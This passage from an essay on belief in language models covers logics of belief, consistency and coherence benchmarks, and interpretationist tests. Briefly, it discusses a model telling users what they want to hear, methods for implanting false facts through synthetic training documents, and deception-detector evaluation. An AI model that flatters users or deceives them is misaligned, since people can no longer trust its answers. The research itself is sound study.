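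| Thinking about what her brother told her | He hasn't repaid the loan |

She believes p in one context and ¬p in the other, but she doesn't believe "p and ¬p" in either. If she tells her sister that he has repaid just after looking at the app, she is saying what she believes in that context. The impossible-worlds model can't make this distinction, because in that model she believes both sentences all the time.

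Elga and Rayo put credences in the rows. A fragmented agent should choose the action with the highest expected utility according to the row for her present situation. They can therefore call her action rational even when her rows conflict.

Maya is again the harder case, because every fragment is closed. Her statement σ is true at no ordinary world, so each of her fragments contains ¬σ. Elga and Rayo let her be wrong about her sentence by allowing worlds where "and" and "not" behave in non-standard ways. They require an agent to rule these out only for the sentences she is attending to.

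Their main example is Dr Watson, who can buy a £5 bet that pays £100 if a complicated sentence about sun and wind is true. The sentence is a contradiction, but at first Watson thinks it might well be true. He then examines it one part at a time, learning how "and" or "or" works in each part and lowering his credence in any world where it works differently. His credence in the sentence eventually falls to 0, so he declines the bet. This resembles Cresswell's proposal but has an answer to Jago's objection, because students recognise the normal use of "and" in a sentence they are looking at, which is different from having checked its use in every sentence at once.

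Schwarz finds fragmentation more promising than impossible worlds but still too crude. People can often combine any two or three of the facts they need but fail to combine seven or eight. Maya knows that her map has six pairs of neighbours and three colours. There are too many facts here for her to think through at a glance, but she doesn't seem to keep them in separate fragments.

### A model with two prompts

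Language models give fragmentation an obvious application. Take the model that denies that Sydney is the capital of Australia when a user asks plainly, but affirms it when the user adds that her teacher said so. We can give it two fragments:

| Context | What the model believes |
|---|---|
| Plain questions | Canberra is the capital, and Sydney isn't |
| The user says that her teacher named Sydney | Sydney is the capital, and Canberra isn't |

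As it stands, the second row only redescribes the answer. The model answers that Sydney is the capital because it is using a fragment that contains this belief, and our reason for positing the fragment is that very answer. A simpler explanation is that the model has a single belief about the capital, that it is Canberra, and gives the answer the user wants to hear. The difference matters because the answer is sincere if the fragment is real, but contradicts what the model believes if the simpler explanation is right.

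However, we can test this because fragments are closed. If the user then asks where the federal government sits, or which city to visit to see a national capital, a model using the second fragment should say Sydney. If it says Canberra, we would have to split the second context into two, with one fragment for the question about the capital and another for questions about travel. If we keep doing this, we end up with a fragment for every question.

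Elga and Rayo warn that with too many kinds of situation, an access table just lists what the agent does in each. They recommend situations fine-grained enough to capture most of the agent's rational behavior, but coarse enough for the table to describe that behavior systematically. They don't require the rows to match parts of the agent's mind, and compare this to how decision theorists assign people credences without saying how the brain stores them.

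This is a reasonable policy for people and for the imaginary aliens Elga and Rayo also want to describe, but we can ask for more with a language model. Researchers could define the contexts by features of the prompt before seeing any answers, infer the fragments from the answers to some of the questions, and use them to predict the rest. They could also look for a difference in the activations that appears whenever the second fragment is supposed to be in use, and check whether changing it changes all the related answers together. Without either kind of evidence, attributing fragments to the model only redescribes its answers.

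### What the logics can represent

Halpern and Pucella show how general this problem is by comparing awareness, algorithmic knowledge, impossible worlds and the syntactic approach, which lists the agent's beliefs directly. If the agent is allowed to consider no ordinary world possible, then for any finite set F of sentences and any consistent description of the basic facts, each approach has a model where the description is true and the agent explicitly believes exactly the sentences in F.

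The proof is short. Each model has one ordinary world, where the basic facts are as described. The rest depends on the approach:

| Approach | Worlds the agent considers possible | How F enters the model |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | none | F is her list of beliefs |
| Awareness | none | F is her awareness set |
| Algorithmic knowledge | none | Her algorithm answers "Yes" to exactly the sentences in F |
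| Impossible worlds | one impossible world | F is the list for that world |

With no worlds to consider, the awareness set is again just a list of her beliefs.

Since F can be anything, we can choose it to refute any axiom of belief, with E in place of B:

| Principle | A set F that refutes it |
|---|---|
| K | p and "if p then q", without q |
| Necessitation | The empty set, since she then believes no logical truth |
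| D | "p and ¬p" |
| 4 | p alone, since she doesn't believe that she believes it |
| 5 | The empty set, since she doesn't believe p and doesn't believe that she doesn't |

Halpern and Pucella prove that the only valid formulas are those of propositional logic. A formula containing the belief operator E is valid only if it stays valid when each distinct Eφ is replaced by its own new basic sentence. "Either she believes p or she doesn't" stays valid under this replacement, but "if she believes p and q, she believes p" does not.

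Some constraints return if the agent must consider at least one ordinary world possible. In the awareness and impossible-worlds approaches, all her beliefs are true at that world, so they must be consistent with each other, which again excludes Nora and Maya. In the impossible-worlds approach, it also follows that an agent who believes that she believes φ does believe φ. This doesn't follow in the awareness approach, because her awareness set can differ from world to world. Closure doesn't return in either approach. The syntactic and algorithmic approaches are unaffected because they don't use worlds to determine what the agent believes.

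Adding probabilities separates awareness from impossible worlds more sharply. Probabilities have to go to some worlds, so the agent can no longer consider none possible. With awareness these worlds are all ordinary, and the usual laws of probability hold whatever the agent is aware of. Carol, who gave probability 0.3 to X, 0.3 to Y and 0.8 to "X or Y", has no model of this kind, because "X or Y" can't be more probable than 0.6. With impossible worlds she needs only three:

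| World | Probability | Sentences true there |
|---|---|---|
| i1 | 0.3 | X, Y, "X or Y" |
| i2 | 0.5 | "X or Y" |
| i3 | 0.2 | none of the three |

The probabilities of the worlds add up to 1 as usual, but sentences can have any probabilities between 0 and 1. In Nora's model, p and ¬p each have probability 1. Halpern and Pucella conclude that impossible worlds are better for describing how things look to an agent with limited reasoning ability.

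This flexibility is useful to someone who already knows what an agent believes and wants to write it down, but it is a disadvantage for someone trying to find out whether a language model has beliefs. Suppose a researcher records a model's answers to a thousand questions and puts the sentences it accepts on the list of one impossible world. The logic fits these answers, but it would have fitted the opposite answers equally well, and it doesn't predict the answer to the next question. *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience* makes a similar point about rationality, that if an agent may consider logically impossible worlds possible, the theory places no requirements on her.

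A logic of belief makes predictions only if it excludes some patterns of answers. A logic that divides beliefs into fragments does this if researchers fix the contexts in advance, because the model's answers within each context must then be consistent. Bjerring and Skipper's logic does it if researchers fix the inference rules and n, the number of reasoning steps. If the rules include modus ponens and n is at least 1, a model that believes p and "if p then q" should be able to answer "yes" when asked about q.

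## How consistent the answers of language models are

An agent who obeys KD45 never believes both a sentence and its negation, and she believes everything that follows from her beliefs. Researchers have tested language models against both conditions by asking them logically related questions and comparing the answers. We can connect the results with the axioms by assuming, for now, that a model believes whatever it answers "Yes" to, as in algorithmic knowledge.

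### Negation and rewording

Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether an albatross is not an organism. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a violation of negation consistency, which requires a model to accept exactly one of p and ¬p. Axiom D is weaker, because it forbids accepting both but allows someone with no view on the matter to accept neither.

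Newer models rarely make the albatross mistake. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 families of questions, each with a base question and four rewordings. One base question gives the premises "if it is raining, the ground is wet" and "it is raining", and asks whether the ground is wet. One rewording asks whether the ground is not wet, and another asks whether it is not the case that the ground is not wet. A third changes the first premise to "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining", and the last changes the verb. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 98.6 percent on the simple negations.

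It did worse when it had to get a whole family right:

| Model | Base question right | All five questions right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, with reasoning | 96.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 92.9% | 86.6% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

Gu and Chen call the last column consistency, but it also measures accuracy, because a model that gave the same wrong answer to all five wordings would fail.

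GPT-5.4's weakest category was nested negation, where it got only half of the 50 families right without reasoning and 94 percent with it. One of these questions puts three negations in front of "cats are mammals". A model that gets it wrong has probably miscounted the negations, as people do, rather than come to believe both that cats are mammals and that they aren't. It accepts one sentence but not an equivalent one, which is a failure of closure under equivalence.

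In the study's strangest result, GPT-5.4 fell from 92 to 20 percent on families about "all" and "some" when reasoning was switched on. It wrongly answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions in this category and made no other errors there. A model that answers "Yes" to a question and "Cannot be determined" to an equivalent one has missed a consequence but hasn't contradicted itself, so these failures, too, violate closure but not axiom D.

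Some apparent inconsistency comes from the way researchers translate logic into English. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) tested 29 models, mostly without a chain of thought. They asked the same negated questions in two forms, "Is it incorrect that …?" and "Is it not correct that …?", and did the same with "invalid" and "not valid". Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 78.5 percent right when the negation was a prefix and 17.5 percent when it was a separate "not". But people often use "Is it not correct that …?" to invite agreement, and Sonnet answered "Yes" to most of these questions. If it read them that way, those answers are consistent with its others.

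### Implication and transitivity

Cheng and colleagues report a simple failure of closure in Macaw, an older question-answering model. It answered that a magpie is a bird and that a bird has wings, but also that a magpie does not have wings. Recent models do this kind of inference well when the premises are in the prompt. GPT-5.4 correctly answered all 50 of Gu and Chen's families about multi-step inferences, in every wording and without reasoning.

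It is harder to test closure for what a model has learned in training. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, tried this with models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters that had been through pre-training only. Such models are not built to answer questions, so the researchers looked at next-word probabilities instead. After "A golden retriever is a", they took the probabilities of "dog" and "mammal" and rescaled each into a probability that the word is an acceptable continuation. Call the results a and b. Every dog is a mammal, so "dog" should never be acceptable when "mammal" isn't. Treating the two as independent, the probability that a model respects the implication is

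1 − a(1 − b).

If a and b are both 0.5, this comes to 0.75, and a model passes if it scores higher. The test is lenient, because an agent with coherent degrees of belief can't score below 0.75. She can't be more confident that something is a dog than that it is a mammal, so b is at least a, and a(1 − b) is at most a(1 − a), which is never more than 0.25.

Even so, larger models failed more often. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model passed the test for 79.7 percent of the implications and the largest for 45.2 percent. The Llama and Qwen families showed the same trend. The trend also appeared in a test of transitivity with the extra premise that every dog is a mammal, where Gemma's pass rate fell from 81.0 to 40.4 percent.

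The reason is that larger models favour the specific word. In the smallest Gemma model, the conclusion was on average 0.17 more probable than the premise, and in the largest it was 0.24 less probable. But most people would also complete the sentence with "dog" and hardly anyone with "mammal", though they are sure that both are true. The rescaling adjusts for the number of plausible continuations but not for this preference. The numbers therefore reflect what the models would write more than what they believe. Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models are worse reasoners.

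### Changing one fact

Another way to test closure is to change one of a model's beliefs and see whether its consequences change too. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with 24 false facts and Llama 3.3 70B. One of the facts was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). They compared three methods:

- a prompt that presents the false fact as convincingly as possible
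- a direct edit to the weights associated with the fact
- further training on 40,000 artificial documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that take the fact for granted

Then they asked questions that depend on the fact without mentioning it. For the cakes, they asked about safety rules in commercial bakeries and had the model estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. The model usually answered as if the false fact were true with the prompt or the documents, but usually not with the direct edit. The edit is like adding one sentence to a belief base without drawing conclusions from it.

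The success of the documents is harder to interpret, because the researchers generated them from a detailed description of a world where the fact is true, and that description included some of the fact's implications. The model may have read about some consequences instead of working them out. A newer experiment by Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, largely avoids this problem. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about up to ten thousand false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in a special tag. They then put a new false fact in the tag, one the model had seen no documents about, and asked about its consequences. For most kinds of fact, the model used the new fact in causal questions and rough estimates nearly as often as models trained on thousands of documents about it. The exception was facts about events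 after the end of the model's original training data.

People can draw conclusions from a sentence they only suppose, without believing it. The original Qwen3-8B also sometimes went along with a false fact in its prompt, but it almost always mentioned that the fact came from there. Both studies therefore also challenged the models. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, a model given the false fact only in its prompt often gave it up in a debate, while models trained on documents usually defended it. Sutradhar and Roger's model fell between the two.

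One of the document-trained models had learned that gravity weakens with the cube of distance (it actually weakens with the square). It used the false law to solve physics problems, and the law also affected its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers gave it a text containing the law and asked what was wrong, it identified the law as false. This looks like an agent with two fragments. It is better evidence for fragments than a single pair of conflicting answers about Sydney, because the researchers had chosen the contexts in advance and, in one of them, the consequences changed along with the belief. The evidence would be stronger if they had also tested for consequences of the true law in the second context.

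### Credences and threshold belief

These tests treat belief as yes-or-no, but people are more confident of some things than of others. Credences, or degrees of belief, represent these differences, and they are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. The simplest way to convert credences into yes-or-no beliefs is to choose a threshold and say that an agent believes whatever she gives a credence above it.

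Suppose Zoe has a credence of 0.9 that her train will be on time and 0.9 that the café at her destination will be open, and treats the two as independent. Her credence that both are true is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If belief requires a credence of at least 0.85, she believes each statement but doesn't believe their conjunction, even though her credences are coherent.

Closure under believed implication (axiom K) fails as well. She might give 0.8 to "p and q", 0.1 to "p and not q" and 0.1 to "neither". Her credence in p is then 0.9, and so is her credence in "if p then q", which is false only when p is true and q isn't. But her credence in q is only 0.8. The five forms of omniscience come apart as follows:

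| Form | Coherent credences, threshold 0.85 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Logical truths | holds | They have credence 1 |
| Logical implication | holds | A consequence is at least as probable as what it follows from |
| Equivalence | holds | Equivalent sentences have the same credence |
| Conjunction | fails | 0.9 and 0.9 can give 0.81 |
| Believed implication | fails | 0.9 and 0.9 can give 0.8 |

Axiom D holds, because a contradiction has credence 0. Zoe also can't believe both p and ¬p, since her credences in them add up to 1. But her beliefs can conflict as a group. In a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, she has a credence of 0.99 that any given ticket will lose. She therefore believes of each ticket that it will lose, but also that one will win. Philosophers call this the lottery paradox. An author who believes each statement in her book but expects an error somewhere is in a similar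 position.

Threshold belief explains why someone might not combine several uncertain beliefs, but not how Maya could miss a logical truth. The negation of her statement about the map is a logical truth, so coherent credences assign it 1, and she believes it at any threshold below 1.

For the same reason, it isn't always a mistake for a model to accept two statements and reject their conjunction. But a conclusion that follows from two premises can be false only if one of them is, so if each premise has a credence of 0.99, the conclusion should have at least 0.98. Uncertainty therefore doesn't justify Macaw's answer about magpies, unless Macaw assigned a lower credence to the premise that magpies are birds or the premise that birds have wings.

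"Probably" isn't closed under conjunction. If Savir will probably be at a party and Ashwin will probably be there too, it doesn't follow that both will probably be there. Hasan and colleagues tested whether models reject this inference. Claude Opus 4.7 did so 99 percent of the time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 96 percent of the time. But Sonnet 4.6 rejected the inference only 56 percent of the time in a second version, where Savir will probably attend an event and will probably give a presentation. The benchmark marks "Yes" as wrong here too, which seems harsh, because if the presentation is at the event, Savir can't give it without attending, so the inference is valid.

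The reverse inference is valid. If it is probable that Savir and Ashwin will both come, it is probable that Savir will. GPT-5.4-mini accepted this inference only 23 percent of the time, and the same inference about Ashwin 66 percent of the time. Rejecting it is a mistake whatever threshold counts as "probable", because a coherent credence in the conclusion is at least as high as the credence in the premise.

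### Probabilities that should add up

With credences, we can replace the yes-or-no axioms with a single standard, coherence. Carol's probabilities for X, Y and "X or Y" allowed an opponent to make a Dutch book against her, which is a combination of bets that lost her money whatever happened. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) recommends testing models with a theorem by Bruno de Finetti, which says that an agent's probabilities for a set of events are coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against the agent. We can apply this test without knowing which events will happen. Andrews suggests asking all the questions within one role, such as that of a weather forecaster, because it isn't clear that a model's probabilities in different roles should agree.

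Whether related questions share a conversation makes a large difference to how consistent the answers are. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models for the probabilities of related future events in 30 scenarios. One example is a film scoring at least 90 percent or at least 95 percent on a review site, where the second can't be more likely than the first. They could make a Dutch book in more than half of the scenarios for almost every model and rule when they asked each question in a separate chat. When they asked the same questions in one conversation, this fell to 10 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

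Filbry and colleagues suggest that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no lasting set of credences shared across chats. Within a single conversation, though, a model can see its earlier answers and choose the next one to fit. If it has given an event a probability of 0.7, it only needs subtraction to give the opposite event 0.3. The result shows that the models can make a set of answers coherent, but not that they had coherent credences before the first question. Filbry and colleagues' count also ignores the size of a mismatch, since even a tiny one allows a Dutch book.

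Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, measured the size of the mismatches, using separate chats throughout. Each item contains some records and an unknown factor that a model has to infer from them. In one, three sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close, and one of them, a gazette, may be careful or careless. The model has to give the probability that the plant will close, the probabilities that the gazette is careful and that it is careless, and the probability of closure in each of these two cases. By the law of total probability,

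P(closes) = P(careful) × P(closes if careful) + P(careless) × P(closes if careless).

The correct values for this item give 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. A model is coherent if its direct answer matches the figure implied by its other answers, even if those answers are wrong.

Potash calls the gap between the two the residual and measures it in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p. Near 50 percent, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. Potash gave seven models the same 1,590 prompts, and asked some of the questions in three ways to find out how much of the incoherence was due to wording.

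| Model | Mean residual | Rewording noise | Persistent residual (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) |
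| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) |

The first column is an average over all items and the other two come from the reworded ones, so only numbers in the same column can be compared. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the mean residual corresponds to less than two percentage points. All seven models were almost exactly coherent on the simplest items, where every number is in the records. The largest residuals came from items with several linked claims and verbal descriptions such as "usually". On those items, the average residual was 0.80 for Haiku and 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

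No single test has covered models from Llama 2 to GPT-6.1 Sol, so nobody can measure how much consistency has improved over that range. But the strongest models are clearly far more consistent than the ones that contradicted themselves about albatrosses and magpies. They still aren't perfectly consistent, since even GPT-6.1 Sol has a small persistent residual that is reliably above zero.

Reasoning before answering accounts for some of the improvement. Filbry and colleagues had models play Twenty Questions and checked whether their probabilities for each animal changed as Bayes' rule requires, given the models' own estimates of how well each animal fit each answer. Without reasoning, the probabilities stopped following the rule after a few questions. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. But longer reasoning doesn't seem to add much. In Potash's test,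 GPT-6.1 Sol used about 400 tokens of reasoning per answer and DeepSeek used about 16,900. When the same model reasoned for longer about one wording of a question than another, its answers were no more coherent.

### Noisy reports

Perhaps the models' beliefs are consistent and only their answers are unreliable. A person with a settled opinion can mishear a question or give a slightly different estimate each time someone asks. If a language model's answers vary only for such reasons, its errors should go in both directions and cancel out when the question is repeated many times.

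Potash's rewordings test this. Write r for the residual on item i in wording k:

r(i, k) = μ(i) + e(i, k)

Here μ(i) is the part that stays the same in all wordings of an item, and e(i, k) is noise that averages out. The differences between the three wordings give an estimate of the noise variance, σ². Averaging the three residuals leaves a noise variance of σ²/3, which Potash subtracts from the squared averages. The square root of what remains, averaged over items, is the persistent residual.

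GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have the same mean residual and nearly the same noise, yet they differ on this measure. GLM's residuals mostly scatter around zero, so noisy reports of coherent credences could explain them. Gemini's scatter around other values, so asking again wouldn't make its answers coherent. The noise explanation also fits Opus 5.5, though the data don't rule out some persistent incoherence. It fails for Haiku and DeepSeek. In most of the models, the persistent incoherence differs from item to item, so a fixed correction can't remove it either.

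This analysis counts every effect of wording as noise. If beliefs depend on context, as in the logics of fragments, a model might instead have slightly different credences when the question begins "How likely is it that …" and when it begins "Estimate the probability that …". A stricter measure counts only the variation between exact repeats of a question as noise. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, applied it to Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text. They gave it short texts, each with exactly one of three labels, and asked for the probability that a label applied and the probability that it didn't. The two should add up to 1, but their sum was off by 0.064 on average, about five times what the variation between identical requests would produce.

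They also tested Qwen3.8-27B on the same questions and obtained its probabilities in two ways. They read off the probabilities the model assigned to "yes" and "no" as the first word of its answer, and they separately had it write out a probability for each.

| Method | Average distance of the sum from 1 | "No" to both, of 480 pairs | "Yes" to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-word probabilities | 0.293 | 196 | 4 |
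| Written probabilities | 0.122 | 10 | 47 |

These methods used the same weights and questions, but their errors went in opposite directions. If the model has one credence for each statement, at least one of the methods systematically misreports it. So the idea that the answers are at fault is partly right, but averaging over more answers from the same method wouldn't remove this systematic error.

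*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence of where such errors arise inside a network. It tested six small open models on completing sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The models gave the correct word a higher probability than an incorrect one only 45 to 58 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Yet inserting "not" shifted the odds towards the correct word in at least 95 percent of cases. When the researchers stopped the later layers from fetching information from earlier words, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 50.5 to 67.8 percent, and the other models improved too. Some parts of these networks process "not" correctly, but later parts override them by promoting words associated with "amphibian", such as "frog".

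This supports the view that a network's answers can fail to reflect what it has computed. But about a third of the answers were still wrong after the intervention, even though Zhou and colleagues report the result for whichever starting layer worked best. Also, the fact that a component processes a word correctly does not by itself show that the whole model has a belief.

Anyone who claims that a language model's beliefs are consistent and that its answers misreport them needs evidence of those beliefs other than the answers. Otherwise the same defense would work for any set of answers, including Llama 2's about the albatross. One could get such evidence by fitting a model of hidden beliefs to many kinds of behavior at once, or by using probes to read beliefs from the activations and testing whether the probes' outputs are coherent.

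## Inferring belief from behavior

If a woman says that it will rain, takes an umbrella and moves her picnic indoors, her belief that it will rain explains all three actions. Someone who doubted her word could still infer the belief from her other two actions. Interpretationists think that having a belief consists in fitting this kind of explanation. On their view, a system has the beliefs and desires that best predict its behavior, assuming it is rational.

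### Rationality as a starting point

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes a way of predicting a system's behavior called the intentional stance. We work out what the system ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will do whatever furthers its goals. We could instead calculate its behavior from the laws of physics, or assume that it works as designed, which is how we know when an alarm clock will ring. Dennett holds that anything whose behavior we can predict reliably and in great detail from the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense.

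Dennett begins by assuming that people believe everything that follows from their beliefs and never believe two contradictory things, then weakens these assumptions where the facts require it. Closure and consistency, which are axioms in KD45, are therefore only a first guess. This gives the right result for Maya, who thinks her three-colour map works. She orders three inks and defends the map to her editor. We can predict both actions from the belief that the map works, but neither from the belief that it doesn't. However, Dennett sets aside the problem of agents with limited powers of inference, so we have no rule for how far to weaken the assumptions.

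We can't infer beliefs from behavior without assuming that the believer is somewhat consistent and draws some inferences. A belief predicts an action only in combination with other beliefs and desires. The belief that it will rain predicts that a woman will take an umbrella only if she wants to stay dry, believes that umbrellas keep people dry, and combines these with her belief about the rain. If Nora believes both that her brother has repaid his loan and that he hasn't, we can't tell whether she will ask him for the money unless we know which belief is active at the time. If a system answers questions at random, no set of beliefs predicts its answers better than any other, so an interpretationist would say that it has no beliefs rather than incoherent ones.

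According to *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, Donald Davidson held that attributing beliefs correctly requires attention to norms of coherence and rationality. Curry (2020), in *Interpretivism and norms*, points out that in practice people use many different standards when they attribute beliefs, and concludes that interpretationists should accept some indeterminacy about what anyone believes.

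### Coherence as a norm

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) treat coherence as a norm that a believer can break. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, but a toaster is arational, because the norm doesn't apply to it. They ask which description could fit a language model.

Hofweber and colleagues argue that whether a model's internal states are beliefs depends on what those states are supposed to do. Falsity alone makes a belief defective, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining something false. In a model that has only been pre-trained, the internal states are supposed to help predict text. A false representation that predicts text well does what it is supposed to do, so they conclude that it isn't a belief. Coherence norms don't apply to such a model either, because it learns from text that contradicts itself, while people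 learn from a world that contains no contradictions. But fine-tuning can reward truthful answers, and the internal states may then acquire truth as a goal and become beliefs.

If a system aims at truth, a mathematical argument supports coherence. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 in both p and ¬p. The Brier score measures its inaccuracy by adding the squared distances between its credences and the truth values (1 for true, 0 for false). Whether p is true or false, the score is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. Credences of 0.5 in each would give a score of 0.50 either way, so the model could become more accurate without learning anything about p. James Joyce proved in 1998 that every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that is more accurate whatever the facts are.

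If a pre-trained model behaves coherently enough for us to predict it from a set of beliefs, interpretationists would say that it has those beliefs, while Hofweber and colleagues would say that it doesn't. The argument of Hofweber and colleagues relies heavily on what a system was trained for, so Herrmann and Levinstein's objection to Shanahan, a comparison with human evolution, applies to it too. The purpose of a system's training also doesn't settle what it believes about a particular sentence, which we need to know to judge whether it lied.

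Hofweber and colleagues do propose a way to measure particular beliefs. They ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of all the ways it might assent, such as "yes" or "sure", to get as(p). The probabilities of all the ways it might dissent give ds(p). The model's credence in p is then:

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

If a model assents to a statement with probability 0.6, dissents with probability 0.2 and otherwise avoids the question, its credence in the statement is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Li and colleagues tested a simple version of this measure, first-word probabilities, and found that the probabilities for a statement and its negation often added up to a number far from 1. Hofweber and colleagues would count this against the model's rationality rather than against the measure. But they acknowledge that the measure takes the model's answers at face value,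 so it fails for a model that has learned to lie.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder turned interpretationism into an experiment. They asked nine language models about 500 cases in each of three domains:

- whether a patient in a US health survey has chronic kidney disease
- whether a certain player in a game of Werewolf is secretly a werewolf
- whether the average result of a social science experiment will be higher in one condition than in the other

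For each case they used 16 prompts, each of which told the model to reason before answering. In the kidney domain the prompts were as follows:

| Kind of prompt | Number | What the model has to give |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical probability | 1 | A number between 0 and 1 |
| Likelihood in words | 1 | A choice from "very unlikely" to "very likely" |
| Range of probabilities | 1 | A choice among five ranges |
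| Plain decision | 1 | Whether to screen the patient |
| Threshold | 4 | Whether to screen, if the rule is to screen at a probability of 5, 10, 20 or 33.3 percent |
| Costs of errors | 4 | Whether to screen, if missing a case is 19, 9, 4 or 2 times as bad as screening a healthy patient |
| Bet | 4 | Whether to accept a bet that wins 19, 9, 4 or 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise |

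The last three kinds match because a bet that wins r points or loses 1 breaks even at a probability of 1/(r + 1). A model that maximizes expected points should therefore accept the 4-point bet exactly when it would screen at a threshold of 20 percent.

The hypothesis is that a single number z, the model's degree of belief, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. The probability that the model writes down varies randomly around z. For each yes-or-no decision j,

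logit Pr(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z), with βⱼ > 0,

where logit(z) is the log-odds of z. Because βⱼ is positive, a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. The model is equally likely to say yes or no when logit(z) = −αⱼ/βⱼ, and βⱼ determines how sharply its decisions change around that point. Suppose the point is z = 0.2. If βⱼ is 2, a model with z = 0.3 says yes about 75 percent of the time. If βⱼ is 10, it does so more than 99 percent of the time.

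These restrictions make the hypothesis testable. Smolin and Wilder note that if the answers could depend on z arbitrarily, a single number could encode any behavior. An impossible world has the same defect, since its list of sentences can fit any answers. The hypothesis also requires the 16 answers to be independent once z is fixed, so z has to account for any dependence between them.

Smolin and Wilder estimated α, β and the other parameters from some of the cases and tested the predictions on others. For each test case, they inferred z from the three probability answers and predicted the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and predicted the probability answers. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases ranked correctly, where guessing would give 0.5. The most capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60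 to 90 percent of the variation in their answers. Weaker models scored much lower. Allowing two hidden numbers per case, or more flexible curves, didn't noticeably improve the predictions.

In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder predicted answers to a kind of prompt they had not used to estimate the parameters. For example, they estimated the parameters from the threshold and cost prompts and then predicted the bets. They also used estimates from two domains to predict answers in the third, and ran a test that combined both changes. Predictions remained accurate for the strongest models but became significantly worse for the weaker ones.

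The weaker models also treated equivalent prompts differently. Many needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to follow the matching threshold. Since their answers still rose and fell with z, Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models have degrees of belief but don't reliably convert them into probabilities. The strongest models showed hardly any such effects. For the best of them, the single written probability had over 90 percent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

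This is good evidence that strong models have something that works like a degree of belief, at least after they have reasoned. But each z concerns one yes-or-no question, and the study doesn't test how the answers to different questions fit together. In one of the Werewolf games, a player knows that two of the six other surviving players are werewolves, so its probabilities that each of them is a werewolf should add up to 2. A model with a degree of belief of 0.5 about each would have a total of 3, which violates closure, but it could still pass the test by betting and voting in perfect agreement with each 0.5.

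The prompts also give a model no reason to mislead. If a model pretended in all 16 answers that Jamie was innocent, the inferred z would describe that pretence rather than the model's belief.

### Goals, context and role-play

To infer an agent's beliefs from its actions, we have to know what it wants. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that this is easier with animals, which we can usually assume want to eat, mate and avoid danger. It is much less clear what a language model wants, if anything, so both its beliefs and its goals are unknown. Smolin and Wilder partly avoid this problem because most of their decision prompts tell the model which goal to adopt. Conversation adds a further difficulty because a model's only actions there are its statements. When two of them conflict, we have no special reason to take either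 as expressing its belief.

Many tests for deception measure what a model believes in one context and assume it believes the same thing in another. Smith and colleagues show how this assumption can fail. They told Google's model Gemini, in its instructions, that it was Qwen, a model from a different developer. Gemini then answered as Qwen and was very hard to persuade otherwise. It didn't behave this way when told to "pretend" to be Qwen or when given an obviously fictional identity. They conclude that the instructions probably changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, Gemini wasn't lying when it said it was Qwen, but a test that relied on its belief from another conversation would classify the claim as a lie.

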